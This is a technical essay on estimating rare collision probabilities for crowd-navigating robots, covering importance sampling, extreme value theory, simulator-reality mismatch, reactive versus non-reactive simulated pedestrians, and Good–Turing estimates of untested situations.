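In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), Arief, Huang and colleagues proved a general result about samplers that cover one failure region and miss another. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the error calculated from the runs very probably stays modest. A tester who relies on the calculated error will therefore probably not notice the problem. Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method and subset simulation can both go wrong in this way. For example, if all the near misses in the first batch involve people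 approaching from the front, the later batches will probably involve frontal approaches too.

A robot in a crowd can hit people in several different ways. In Malmir and colleagues' tests with ten pedestrians, most collisions involved a pedestrian approaching faster than the robot. A sampler that concentrated on fast walkers could miss many of the other collisions.

If the tester knows about both regions, drawing half of the runs around 4 and half around −4 gives a relative error of 10% with about 450 runs in total, as before. The standard precaution against unknown regions is to draw some of the runs from the original test distribution. This keeps the weights from becoming enormous, but it finds an unknown region no faster than plain sampling does. By the rule of three, the tester needs about 95,000 runs from the original distribution to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision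 below −4.

The problem also appears in tests of current methods. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, tested an existing improved cross-entropy method on a function with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook. In the hardest version, the average of 50 estimates was 24% away from the true value, although the estimates varied by only about 7%. Doubling the number of components in the sampling distribution increased the error. Their own method begins with a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces extreme values more often and so explores more widely. It reduced the error to 8%, but its estimates varied by 15%, so a tester comparing the two methods by spread alone would have chosen the less accurate one.

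### What recent methods achieve

Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, present subset adaptive importance sampling. The method combines subset simulation with several sampling distributions that adapt separately, which makes the distributions less likely to concentrate in one failure region. On a standard test function with four failure regions and a failure probability of 6.4 in 100,000, it found all four regions, while a competing method based on cross-entropy found only two. Helal and Elvira report accurate estimates for probabilities from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

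Another test varied the number of random inputs while keeping the failure probability at 2.3 in 10,000. With 80 inputs, an older form of subset simulation gave an estimate about 40 million times too low, while the new method came within about 10% of the true value. The new method used seven to nine rounds of 15,000 runs each, in total roughly a tenth as many runs as plain sampling would need for similar precision. That reduction is useful but much smaller than the factor of 7,000 in the one-dimensional example.

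Renganathan and Booth reduce the number of simulation runs needed by using a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the results of simulations that haven't been run. Their method fits the surrogate to the runs so far, uses it to decide where to sample next, and repeats. The final estimate is the failure probability the surrogate predicts, plus a correction calculated from the simulation runs. For a steel shaft under bending and twisting, with a failure probability of 4.7 in a million, fewer than 100 runs gave a good estimate. Plain sampling would need about 21 million runs for a relative error of 10%.

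The shaft has only five random inputs, all continuous, and its stress changes smoothly with each of them. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that their method scales poorly to many inputs, needs a known input distribution, and doesn't directly handle discrete choices. The method keeps drawing a slowly shrinking share of its samples from the original distribution, which guarantees that it will reach every failure region if sampling continues forever. This guarantee doesn't cover a test that stops after 100 runs.

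These conditions are hard to meet in a crowd. An episode of the original CrowdNav task depends on a few dozen random numbers, but a 50-second CrowdNav++ episode depends on more than a thousand, many of them yes-or-no decisions. The robot's response is also not smooth, because a CrowdNav policy picks from a fixed set of moves, so a tiny change in a pedestrian's position can switch it from passing on the left to passing on the right.

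An estimate with a small standard error is still not a certificate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a bound that holds at a stated confidence for a finite number of runs. They draw a share α of the runs from a region that looks dangerous and the rest from the original distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With a probability of at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is then no more than

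p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

where V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. If the dangerous region is well chosen, V is small and the bound approaches the true value in proportion to 1/n, rather than the 1/√n of plain sampling.

The researchers tested the bound on two systems with failure probabilities near 1%. In the first, a car had to brake behind another, and the failure probability was 0.845%. The bound approached that value much faster than a binomial bound from plain sampling. The second was a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, which failed in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, the new bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound was 1.43%.

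For much rarer events, the last term of the formula becomes an obstacle. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6W/n, however good the sampler is, and W is always greater than 1, so a tester needs at least 8.6 million runs to show that p is below 1 in a million. Plain sampling can show the same with 3 million collision-free runs. The method is therefore most useful for tightly bounding a failure probability that is not far below the limit.

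Arief and colleagues obtain a guarantee in another way. They train a classifier to draw a boundary that is certain to contain the whole failure region, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. This gives an upper bound, which a poor classifier can make too high but not too low. The guarantee depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a combination of disturbances causes a failure, increasing any of them still causes one. A related paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), adds that even under this assumption the cross-entropy method can give an estimate that is too low without any warning. Crowds do not satisfy the assumption, because a pedestrian who steps one metre to the left may walk into the robot, while one who steps two metres passes safely behind it.

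### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate a collision probability without any collisions. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a thousand-year flood from a century of records. For a robot, the tester records the smallest gap in each episode, chooses a threshold that counts as a near miss, and looks at how far the near misses go beyond it. Under fairly general conditions, and for a threshold far enough into the tail, the chance that a near miss goes beyond the threshold by more than y is approximately

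(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A collision is a near miss that uses up the whole gap.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 episodes have a smallest gap below 20 centimetres, and the scale σ is 4 centimetres. The estimated collision probability is 1% times the chance that the gap in such an episode shrinks all the way to zero, 20 centimetres beyond the threshold. That chance depends strongly on ξ.

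| Shape ξ | Estimated collision probability |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0 | 7 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 17 in 100,000 |

With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so the tester cannot distinguish between the last three rows. The first row, which gives zero, is only two standard errors from the third. More near misses narrow the range, but the tester must still assume that the same curve continues all the way to contact.

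This is doubtful for a learned policy. CrowdNav's reward penalizes gaps below 20 centimetres, so a policy may behave quite differently inside that distance than just outside it. In a dense crowd, a gap of 10 centimetres can also be a slow, well-controlled pass with no real danger of contact. And some collisions have no near misses leading up to them. If a person steps out from behind a door, the robot may not have time to stop, and testers can't predict whether it will from a thousand comfortable trips down the same corridor. The method's main advantage is that testers can apply it to recordings of real robots, where importance sampling is impossible because nobody can resample the pedestrians.

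### Results from driving, and the gap in crowd navigation

Accelerated testing has gone furthest with self-driving cars. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng (2024) argue that the rarity of events makes learning difficult as well as measurement. A neural network trained to cause or avoid crashes gets almost no useful information from ordinary driving, and noise from the rest of the data obscures the few informative moments. Dangerous combinations of movements are also hard to find by search, because there are many vehicles and each can move in many ways.

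Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a remedy in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, so that the model trained mostly on situations that affect safety. The model controlled the surrounding traffic, including when another car made a dangerous manoeuvre. Importance weights then corrected the measured crash rate. The f(x) that these weights require came from modelling other drivers' normal behaviour on large recordings of real driving. In tests of a real automated car on physical tracks with simulated traffic, the method was between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

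Researchers do not appear to have published a collision probability for a crowd-navigation policy estimated with importance sampling, the cross-entropy method or subset simulation. Some have worked on related problems. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024) is about recognizing and avoiding people who behave unexpectedly, which could make a policy safer but does not measure how safe it is. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) is about explaining a robot's abilities to people, though it cites both CrowdNav and adaptive stress testing.

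*SocRATES* (2024) comes closer to a search for difficult situations. A language model writes instructions for each simulated pedestrian, such as to wait until the robot makes a particular gesture. This can produce scenes that random goals never would. But the probability of such a scene occurring is unknown, so a tester can't weight a collision in it to estimate how often collisions happen.

The lack of such studies is surprising, since the original CrowdNav task is small enough for most of these methods. One reason may be that benchmark policies still collide often enough for plain sampling to measure their collision rates. Faster sampling would be more useful in photorealistic simulators, where each episode takes a lot of compute, or for policies that collide less than once in a million trips.

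### The probabilities in the tails

The weight f(x)/q(x) corrects for the tester's choice of q, but not for errors in f. Subset simulation relies on f to generate new runs, and adaptive stress testing relies on it to identify likely failures. Koren and colleagues list accurate models of everyone in the scene as a requirement of their method. For rare collisions, f has to be accurate for rare behaviour, where researchers have the fewest observations of real people.

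Small errors there have large effects. In the one-number example, with collisions only above 4, suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 swerves with twice the usual spread, perhaps because they are drunk or looking at a phone. The collision probability rises from 3.2 to 5.4 in 100,000. A researcher who fitted the model to a few hundred observed pedestrians would probably not have seen one such person. Importance sampling could then estimate the model's 3.2 in 100,000 to within 1%, although the true probability is 5.4 in 100,000.

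Current benchmarks draw their crowds from distributions that nobody intended to match how often real pedestrians behave in a given way. *SoNIC* (2024) presents the sudden goal changes of CrowdNav's pedestrians as a feature that makes navigation challenging, but real pedestrians in a corridor do not change destination every few steps. In this simulator, abandoning a goal is as likely as keeping it, so a stress-testing adversary would incur no extra penalty for making people turn at the worst possible moment. An importance sampler would then give those collisions far more weight than they would have among real people.

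## Do simulated pedestrians respond to robots as people do?

A simulator can draw its crowds from the wrong distribution in many ways. For a robot, one of the most important is how people respond when it comes near them. The total variation distance sets a limit on how much such errors can matter. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

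TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

Let P be the distribution of real episodes for one robot in one building, and Q the simulator's distribution for the same robot. The distance between P and Q is the share of simulated episodes that would have to be replaced to turn Q into P. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no episodes in common.

A collision is one of the events A, so the real and simulated collision probabilities can differ by up to the total variation distance. Suppose a simulator is perfect except that its pedestrians never ignore the robot, while real people do in one trip in 1,000. The total variation distance is then 0.001. If the simulated collision probability is 1 in a million and every real trip in which people ignore the robot ends in a collision, the real probability is about 1 in 1,000.

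To conclude from a simulation that the real collision probability is below 1 in a million, a tester needs the simulated bound and the distance to total less than that. For example, each could be less than 1 in 2 million.

### Why recordings of people cannot confirm the match

Suppose one real episode in a million contains behaviour that the simulator never produces. By the rule of three, a tester would have to record about 3 million real episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing that behaviour at least once, and would then have to recognize that the simulator cannot produce it.

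Existing recordings of pedestrians are probably too small to include a one-in-a-million behaviour. Researchers who predict pedestrian movement have mostly relied on five scenes known as ETH and UCY, which contain 2,068 people according to *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021). In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) extracted about 121,000 pedestrian tracks from 44 videos of people walking through cities. Even if every track counted as a separate episode, the chance of finding such a behaviour would be 0.2% in the older recordings and 11% in the newer ones. Both sets show people walking among other people, so they contain almost no information about how anyone reacts to a robot.

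In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) presented a bound on the failure probability that is essentially the exact binomial bound and assumes that the simulator represents reality exactly. They then calculated how much confidence remains if the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by up to α.

An upper bound calculated from simulated trips may be very unlikely to cover the real collision rate. If a policy collides in 0.2% of simulated trips and 1.2% of real ones, a 95% upper bound calculated from 500 simulated trips with Vincent and colleagues' formula will cover the real rate only 26% of the time. With 5,000 trips the chance is practically zero, because the larger sample brings the bound closer to the simulated rate. Vincent and colleagues propose choosing α in advance and raising the bound to allow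 for it, though they concede that specifying α may be difficult.

Measuring the mismatch takes as much data as measuring the risk. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) describes a method that gives the robot and its simulator the same starting state and command, and records the largest difference in N comparisons. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at most a fraction ε of future differences will exceed that maximum. For ε of 1 in a million and 95% confidence, N is about 3 million, which again follows the rule of three, but each of these trials needs a physical robot.

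One objection to the argument from total variation is that it counts harmless differences. Real people sway as they walk, unlike simulated discs, so the total variation distance between real and simulated motion in full detail is probably 1 for every crowd simulator. The difference that matters, between the real and simulated collision probabilities, could still be small. But to measure that difference directly, a tester would need to know the real collision probability, and then wouldn't need the simulator.

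A more promising approach is to argue that the simulated crowd is harder for the robot to navigate than the real one. The simulated collision rate would then be a safe overestimate, even if the simulator were very inaccurate. This argument depends on how much the simulated people help the robot avoid collisions.

### Identical agents that know everything

Crowd simulators were mostly developed for films, games and evacuation studies, where virtual people can brush against each other without harm. In *From Crowd Simulation to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Fraichard and Levesy (2020) asked whether the rules that steer these virtual people could safely steer a robot. They identified two assumptions that would fail for a real robot: that all agents follow the same rule, and that each agent knows the exact state of its neighbours. They then relaxed these assumptions for three representative techniques.

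Fraichard and Levesy concluded that all three techniques would cause collisions in the real world. ORCA depends on the first assumption, since each agent relies on its neighbour to make half of every correction.

According to *GROVE* (2026), a paper on generating pedestrian scenes from written descriptions, most simulators still give every pedestrian the same behavioural model.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues showed how much a uniform crowd can help a robot. In CrowdNav, they compared their "Blind Planner", a robot with no sensors, with ORCA, several learned policies and a simple planner that drives straight at the goal and stops when a person is within 20 centimetres. The simulated people crossed a circle and received a new goal on the far side whenever they arrived, so the robot never had the space to itself. They tested eight crowd sizes, from 5 to 49 people, with 100 random arrangements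 of each.

The blind robot, which has no sensors, reached its goal faster among ORCA pedestrians than a robot steered by ORCA, however dense the crowd was. It did well because the simulated people avoided it, so a benchmark with ORCA pedestrians cannot measure a robot's ability to avoid people. Among social-force pedestrians, the same blind robot collided in more than 70% of cases, and the simple planner stopped reaching its goal above about 0.2 people per square metre.

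The crowd used in training also affected how the learned policies behaved. Those trained among ORCA pedestrians were more cautious, while those trained among social-force pedestrians were faster and collided more. In tests with ORCA crowds, no learned policy clearly beat the planner that drives straight and stops.

Mavrogiannis and colleagues recommended the social force model as the more demanding test, but later results do not support this as a general rule. In Yao and colleagues' simulations, the CrowdNav++ policy collided about half as often among social-force pedestrians as among ORCA pedestrians. *Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios* (Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis, 2024) describes social-force agents as "much more subservient" than ORCA agents. Results can differ because a social-force pedestrian's repulsion settings determine how much it makes way,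 so the model's name alone is a poor guide to how hard a crowd will be to navigate.

Wang and colleagues' results indicate how misleading a familiar crowd can be. They ran the same 2,155 street scenes with three kinds of pedestrian. Some replayed their recorded paths exactly, while others followed either the social force model or Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts where people will walk. The table shows how often two policies hit a pedestrian.

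| Pedestrians in the test | Policy trained with social-force pedestrians | Policy trained with replayed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Social force | 7.6% | 1.8% |
| Replayed | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Trajectron++ | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Testing only with the social-force pedestrians used in training would have given a collision rate of 7.6%, about a third of the rate with either replayed people or Trajectron++ pedestrians. Replayed people cannot make way for the robot, which could explain some of the increase. But Trajectron++ pedestrians take the robot into account, and the policy hit them just as often.

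The policy did not transfer well even to other social-force pedestrians. In Arena, a separate simulator with its own version of the social-force model, it hit someone in 39.4% of 160 scenarios, while the policy trained on replayed people did so in 13.8%.

### What an invisible robot fixes and what it distorts

If simulated pedestrians step aside too readily, the simplest correction is to make the robot invisible to them. This prevents a robot that cannot detect pedestrians from succeeding because they move out of its way. It is also the usual way to make a simulated crowd harder to navigate than a real one.

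Making simulated people ignore the robot is only a partial remedy, because real people can react in ways that are worse than ignoring it. People sometimes walk up to a robot out of curiosity. Mavrogiannis and colleagues also describe the "reciprocal dance", in which a robot fails to predict a person's movement and surprises them, the person reacts unpredictably, and both swerve from side to side. Neither can happen if the simulated person doesn't know the robot is there. The simulated people also avoid one another by the usual rules, with exact knowledge of everyone else's position and speed.

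The invisible setting distorts results in the opposite direction. A simulated pedestrian can walk into a robot that has stopped to let it pass, where a real person would normally walk around the robot, and the benchmark counts this as a collision like any other. Training in such a crowd also encourages long detours. In a dense crowd, a robot whose planner assumes no cooperation may find no safe path and stop moving, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Stratton and colleagues call the invisible setting unrealistic, since most robots are large enough for people to notice, and recommend testing with visible robots.

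Real people respond differently to a robot than to another pedestrian. Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, fitted a social force model to recordings of people near a mobile robot. When they modelled the robot as another person, the predicted positions were off by 0.75 metres on average. When they gave the robot a separate repulsive force, the error fell to 0.59 metres. The fitted force from the robot was about four times as strong as the force between people.

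These recordings suggest that many people keep well clear of a robot, so a simulated crowd that ignores the robot is probably harder to navigate, on average, than a real one. However, the model's average error of 59 centimetres is three times the gap at which CrowdNav starts to penalize a robot for being too close, so the model cannot predict which close passes will end in contact. Agrawal and colleagues also modelled only repulsion, though they acknowledged that some people approach a robot or ignore it.

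### The same policy in reactive and non-reactive crowds

Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much difference the pedestrians' reactions make in *Learning When to Adapt*. They put 20 ORCA pedestrians in a 12-metre square, as in CrowdNav++, and varied only which of them took the robot into account. None did in the non-reactive crowd (the invisible setting), all did in the reactive crowd, and half did in the mixed crowd. Each policy completed 1,250 episodes in each crowd.

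Two of the policies use Yao and colleagues' cautious design, which widens its safety margins when its predictions are poor. One learned in a non-reactive crowd and the other in a reactive one.

| Policy | Collisions, non-reactive crowd | Collisions, mixed crowd | Collisions, reactive crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 29.20% | 11.84% | 0.72% |
| CrowdNav++ | 20.80% | 14.56% | 5.44% |
| Cautious design, trained in a non-reactive crowd | 2.80% | 1.36% | 0.00% |
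| Cautious design, trained in a reactive crowd | 40.48% | 17.60% | 0.80% |
| Santjoko and colleagues' adaptive policy | 4.48% | 3.92% | 0.72% |

The version of the policy trained in a reactive crowd collided in 10 of 1,250 episodes when people made way for it and in 506 of 1,250 when they did not, with the same robot, number of people and size of space. If one in 1,000 of its trips in a building took place among people who ignored it, those trips alone would give it an overall collision probability of about 1 in 2,500 per trip.

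Which policy appeared safer also depended on a single simulator setting, whether the simulated people reacted to the robot. CrowdNav++ collided half as often as the version trained in a reactive crowd when people did not react, but almost seven times as often when they did.

Training in a non-reactive crowd makes robots cautious but slow, so researchers do not simply train every robot that way. When people did make way, the version trained to expect no help took 16.2 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 10.7 seconds for the version trained in a reactive crowd. Santjoko and colleagues' own policy estimates from each person's recent movement whether they are reacting to the robot, and becomes more cautious near those who are not. In reactive crowds it took 11.0 seconds.

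For every policy in the table, the non-reactive crowd produced the most collisions of the three, which supports using the invisible setting as a pessimistic test. But the adaptive policy collided slightly more often in another crowd, where each person had a 5% chance at every time step of switching between reacting and not reacting. It collided in 5.52% of episodes there, against 4.48% in the fully non-reactive crowd. The difference is within sampling error (69 collisions against 56), but a real difference is plausible because a person who makes way and then stops can mislead a robot more than one who never makes way.

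Nobody knows which of these crowds is closest to the people in a given building. It is also hard to tell from movement alone who is reacting. In simulation, Santjoko and colleagues' estimator was correct about 85% of the time. On recordings of real people around a moving robot, its balanced accuracy was 73% (random guessing would give 50%).

### Pedestrians in a hurry

People who react to a robot also differ in how they react. Someone late for a train leaves smaller gaps and waits less than someone out for a stroll. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PopNavShift*, published in September 2026, tested whether such differences change which robot controller looks best. They compared three:

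- a reactive controller, which changes course when a conflict is imminent;
- an early-yielding controller, which pulls aside and waits for the person to pass;
- ORCA, which expects the person to do half the work.

The simulated people were based on 600 synthetic personas, each with a description that included patience, attitude to risk and trust in technology. From each description, Google's language model Gemini 3.7 Flash predicted how that person would act in eight encounters with a robot, for example by slowing down, yielding or making a detour. A fixed formula turned these predictions into seven settings for a simulated pedestrian, such as a walking speed between 0.6 and 1.8 metres per second and a preferred distance from the robot between 30 centimetres and 1.2 metres.

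Tan and colleagues then replayed 312 encounters with every combination of the three controllers and eight groups of pedestrians, for a total of 7,488 robot runs. They also ran every encounter without a robot to calculate how much the robot delayed each person.

In the most tightly controlled comparison, the researchers gave a deadline to 202 personas who had been in little or no hurry and changed nothing else in their descriptions. The language model changed at least one answer for 201 of them. The researchers then checked whether the deadline reversed the ranking of each pair of controllers in each type of encounter. Rankings reversed in 8.6% of cases when measured by the robot's travel time, 22.4% by the average delay to pedestrians, and 23.9% by the delay to the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians. Pedestrians with a deadline lost less time to the reactive and ORCA robots than they did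 without one, but more to the robot that pulled aside.

A robot's travel time is therefore a poor predictor of whether a result will hold for other people. Most benchmarks report travel time, but few report how long the robot delayed people.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Tan and colleagues did not calibrate the personas on real pedestrians' behaviour, and they say that their results should not be read as estimates of how deadlines affect real people. In a smaller set of encounters, replacing the formula with a simpler one raised the share of reversals in average delay from 24.5% to 37.5%. In another subset, changing the model that moves the pedestrians raised it from 10.5% to 35.2%. Some reversals may also be trivial, because the researchers treated two controllers as tied only if their delays were within 0.02 seconds of each other.

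*PopNavShift* also does not show whether hurry reverses rankings by collision rate. Over all pedestrian groups, the controllers hit someone in 2.1% to 5.4% of runs, but the paper reports reversals only for time and delay. Santjoko and colleagues' results are more direct evidence that changing the crowd can change how policies rank on collisions.

### Are density and space more important?

Stratton and colleagues concluded, in apparent contrast, that crowd density and narrow spaces hurt navigation performance most, and that mixing the rules simulated people followed had a less pronounced effect. They tested eight navigation methods in a modified version of CrowdNav, starting from 15 people in a 10-metre square. They varied the density of the crowd, the width of the space, the directions in which people walked and the mixture of rules they followed, one at a time, and ran 500 scenarios for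 each condition.

Their correlations with the success rate do not quite match that summary. (A success was a trip that reached the goal without a collision.)

| Factor | Rank correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Higher density | −0.878 |
| More difficult mixture of rules | −0.778 |
| More difficult walking directions | −0.524 |
| Wider space | 0.641 |

Density has the strongest correlation with success, followed by the mixture of rules and then width. The researchers rank width above the mixture of rules in their summary because width also affected how close the robot came to people, while the mixture had no significant effect on that distance. Success is the more relevant measure for collisions.

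The correlations are also a weak basis for comparing the size of effects. A rank correlation measures how consistently success falls as a factor gets more difficult, not how far it falls. It also depends on the range tested. Stratton and colleagues varied density sevenfold, from 0.05 to 0.35 people per square metre. But in their most difficult mixture, 8 of the 15 people still made way for others, while four walked straight ahead regardless and three stood still. They never tested a crowd in which everyone ignored the robot.

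Santjoko and colleagues held crowd density fixed, with 20 simulated pedestrians in 144 square metres. That is 0.14 people per square metre, almost the same as the 0.15 in Stratton and colleagues' starting scenario. Switching off the whole crowd's reactions raised one policy's collision rate from 0.8% to 40.5%. A large enough change to the pedestrians' rules can therefore greatly affect the collision rate.

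Stratton and colleagues also found that variety by itself does not make a crowd difficult. A mixture of ORCA and social-force pedestrians was easier for the robot than ORCA pedestrians alone, because the social-force pedestrians gave way readily. Crowds became harder when the researchers added pedestrians who paid no attention. A benchmark with a varied crowd may therefore be easier than one with identical pedestrians, if the varied pedestrians all tend to give way.

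Changing one factor at a time also hides how factors interact. In Tan and colleagues' simulations, the average delay to pedestrians varied by 2.23 seconds between groups of people when the available width was 1.8 metres, but by only 0.50 seconds when it was 4.2 metres. In a wide space, people and robots can compensate for each other's habits. Part of the difference came from runs that the robots failed to complete, and the trend was less regular without those runs. The results still suggest that pedestrians' behaviour matters most in the narrow spaces that Stratton and colleagues identified as difficult.

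People who do not make way probably matter more for rare collisions than these averages suggest. A robot in a quiet corridor seldom meets a dense crowd, and if most people walk around it, many of its few collisions will involve people who do not. An operator could estimate their share by recording encounters. If 10% of people fail to make way, about 900 encounters are enough to estimate that share with a relative standard error of 10%. A robot that makes 200 trips a day and meets one person on each would record that many in less than a week. If the share is 1 in 1,000, the same precision takes about 100,000 encounters, or 500 days.

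## What can be said about situations the test never produced?

Besides making way for a robot or failing to, people run round corners, drop bags and sometimes block it on purpose. Coverage is the share of situations a robot will meet in use that its tests represent. It can be low even if the simulated pedestrians walk realistically.

Some situations are missing from a test only because the simulator has not sampled them yet. In CrowdNav++, some seed would send four fast walkers at the robot from four sides at once, even if none of the 500 test seeds does. The 0.6% upper bound on the collision rate, calculated from 500 episodes without a collision, already accounts for such cases because each episode could have produced any layout in the test distribution.

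Other situations are missing because the simulator cannot generate them. The people in CrowdNav++ are discs that never exceed 1.5 metres per second, so a running child will not appear however many episodes are run, and the bound does not apply to collisions with running children. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2024) met this problem with a real robot in *Structured Graph Network for Constrained Robot Crowd Navigation with Low Fidelity Simulation*. They trained its policy among simulated pedestrians, 80% of whom ignored the robot while the rest reacted to it. In a university building, the robot reached its goals without collisions whether or not people reacted to it. It failed when people deliberately blocked its path, which no simulated pedestrian had done.

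### How fast combinations grow

Designers can add children, bags and blockers to a simulator, but each addition multiplies the number of combinations to test. Suppose they describe an encounter by ten factors, such as crowd density, corridor width, walking speed and lighting, and divide each into five levels. That gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations (usually called cells).

A test of 500 episodes can reach at most 0.005% of these cells. If all cells were equally likely, random sampling would take about 163 million episodes on average to reach every cell. That is about 50 days of computing at the speed of Malmir and colleagues' simulator, and an eleventh factor would make it more than five times as long. One episode without a collision is very weak evidence about a cell, since the 95% upper confidence bound on the collision probability there is still 95%.

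Real encounters fall into some cells far more often than others, however. A few cells may account for most of a robot's working day, while others, such as a dense crowd in a hospital corridor at 3 a.m., hardly ever occur. The total probability of the untested cells therefore matters more than their number.

### Estimating the missing mass

Statisticians call the total probability of the kinds of situation that have not yet appeared in a sample the missing mass. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) presents the problem as that of a zoologist on an island with an unknown number of species, who wants to know how likely the next animal is to belong to a new one. The standard estimate, published in 1953, carries the names of the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

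estimated missing mass = f₁/n

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

Kinds already seen can help estimate the probability of unseen kinds because the chance of seeing a kind exactly once is closely related to the chance of never seeing it. A kind with probability p has a chance of (1 − p)^n of staying unseen in n observations, so the average missing mass is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds. The chance of seeing that kind exactly once is np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the average value of the estimate f₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1) over all kinds. On average, the estimate therefore equals the missing mass after n − 1 observations, which is almost the same as the missing mass after n.

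If a tester sorts 500 encounters between people and a robot into kinds, and 40 kinds appear exactly once, then an estimated 8% of future encounters (40/500) will be of kinds not yet seen. For a robot with 200 encounters a day, that is about 16 a day.

The estimate is fairly rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error between 0.608/n and 0.618/n for n observations, which means a typical error of up to 3.5 percentage points with 500 observations. By the same formula, reducing the typical error to 1 in 10,000 could require about 60 million observations.

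A tester who only needs an upper bound can get one with far less data by freezing the list of kinds and collecting new encounters. Each new encounter either fits a kind on the list or does not, so the rule of three applies. If 30,000 new encounters in a row all fit, the missing mass is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

Both methods assume that the encounters are independent draws from a distribution that does not change. A school visit would break this assumption by producing 30 encounters with running children in one morning. The tester would record 30 sightings of one kind from a single event, and the estimate would be too low. One remedy is to treat each day as one observation and note which kinds appeared in it. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) analyses data of this form, assuming that a given kind is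 equally likely to appear in every unit (here, a day). Weekends and flu seasons would violate even that assumption. The remedy also shrinks the sample, since 50 days of records would count as only 50 observations.

### What counts as a kind?

The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides encounters into kinds. If the only kind is "a person near the robot", the same 500 encounters give an estimated missing mass of zero. If a kind includes everyone's exact position, every encounter is unique and the estimate is 100%.

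Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured this effect in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gave 14 kinds, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement increased the share of probability in kinds with few examples. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples.

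Pal and colleagues used observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives an unseen kind a probability of zero, so that 95% is not a missing mass. Neighbouring recordings also overlapped by half, so they were not independent. But the direction of the effect is certain, because splitting a kind can never give any of the resulting kinds more examples than the original had.

Grouping situations into kinds is useful for safety testing when the policy is about equally safe within each kind, because a few tests can then represent the rest. With a neural network, nobody knows in advance where the boundaries between such kinds lie.

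### Simulated episodes and real logs

The Good–Turing estimate for simulated episodes is the predicted share of future simulated episodes that will be of new kinds. It falls towards zero as the simulator runs, even if the simulator can't produce a running child. It also adds little to the collision bound, which already covers every episode the simulator can generate.

The estimate is more useful for records of real encounters. If a hospital logs 10,000 encounters over 50 days and 30 kinds appear only once, about 0.3% of future encounters will be of kinds missing from the log, or roughly four a week. The tester can also check the log for encounters the simulator could not have produced. If there are 150, another 1.5% of encounters are outside the test.

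At worst, then, simulation provides no evidence about 1.8% of encounters. With one encounter per trip and a limit of one collision in 10,000 trips, the robot could collide in at most 1 in 180 of these untested encounters, even if it never collided in any others. It might well manage this, because a slow robot that stops for anything unfamiliar could handle many situations its designers never imagined. But the evidence for that would have to come from something other than the simulated collision rate.

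### Heavy tails

Testing and repair can remove most of the danger if it comes from a few kinds of situation. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a large share of the danger comes from a huge number of kinds, each very rare. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk on self-driving cars, compares two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. Engineers test each car for a billion miles and fix every problem they see.

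The first car has 100 kinds of surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The engineers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The engineers see only 1% of them, and after they fix those, the car meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

Before any repairs, both cars would have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, but the Good–Turing estimate would distinguish them. About 990 of the second car's surprises would be the only one of their kind, compared with almost none of the first car's, so the second car's next surprise would have a 99% chance of being of a new kind. Developers of social robots could do the same calculation with their own records of failures and near misses.

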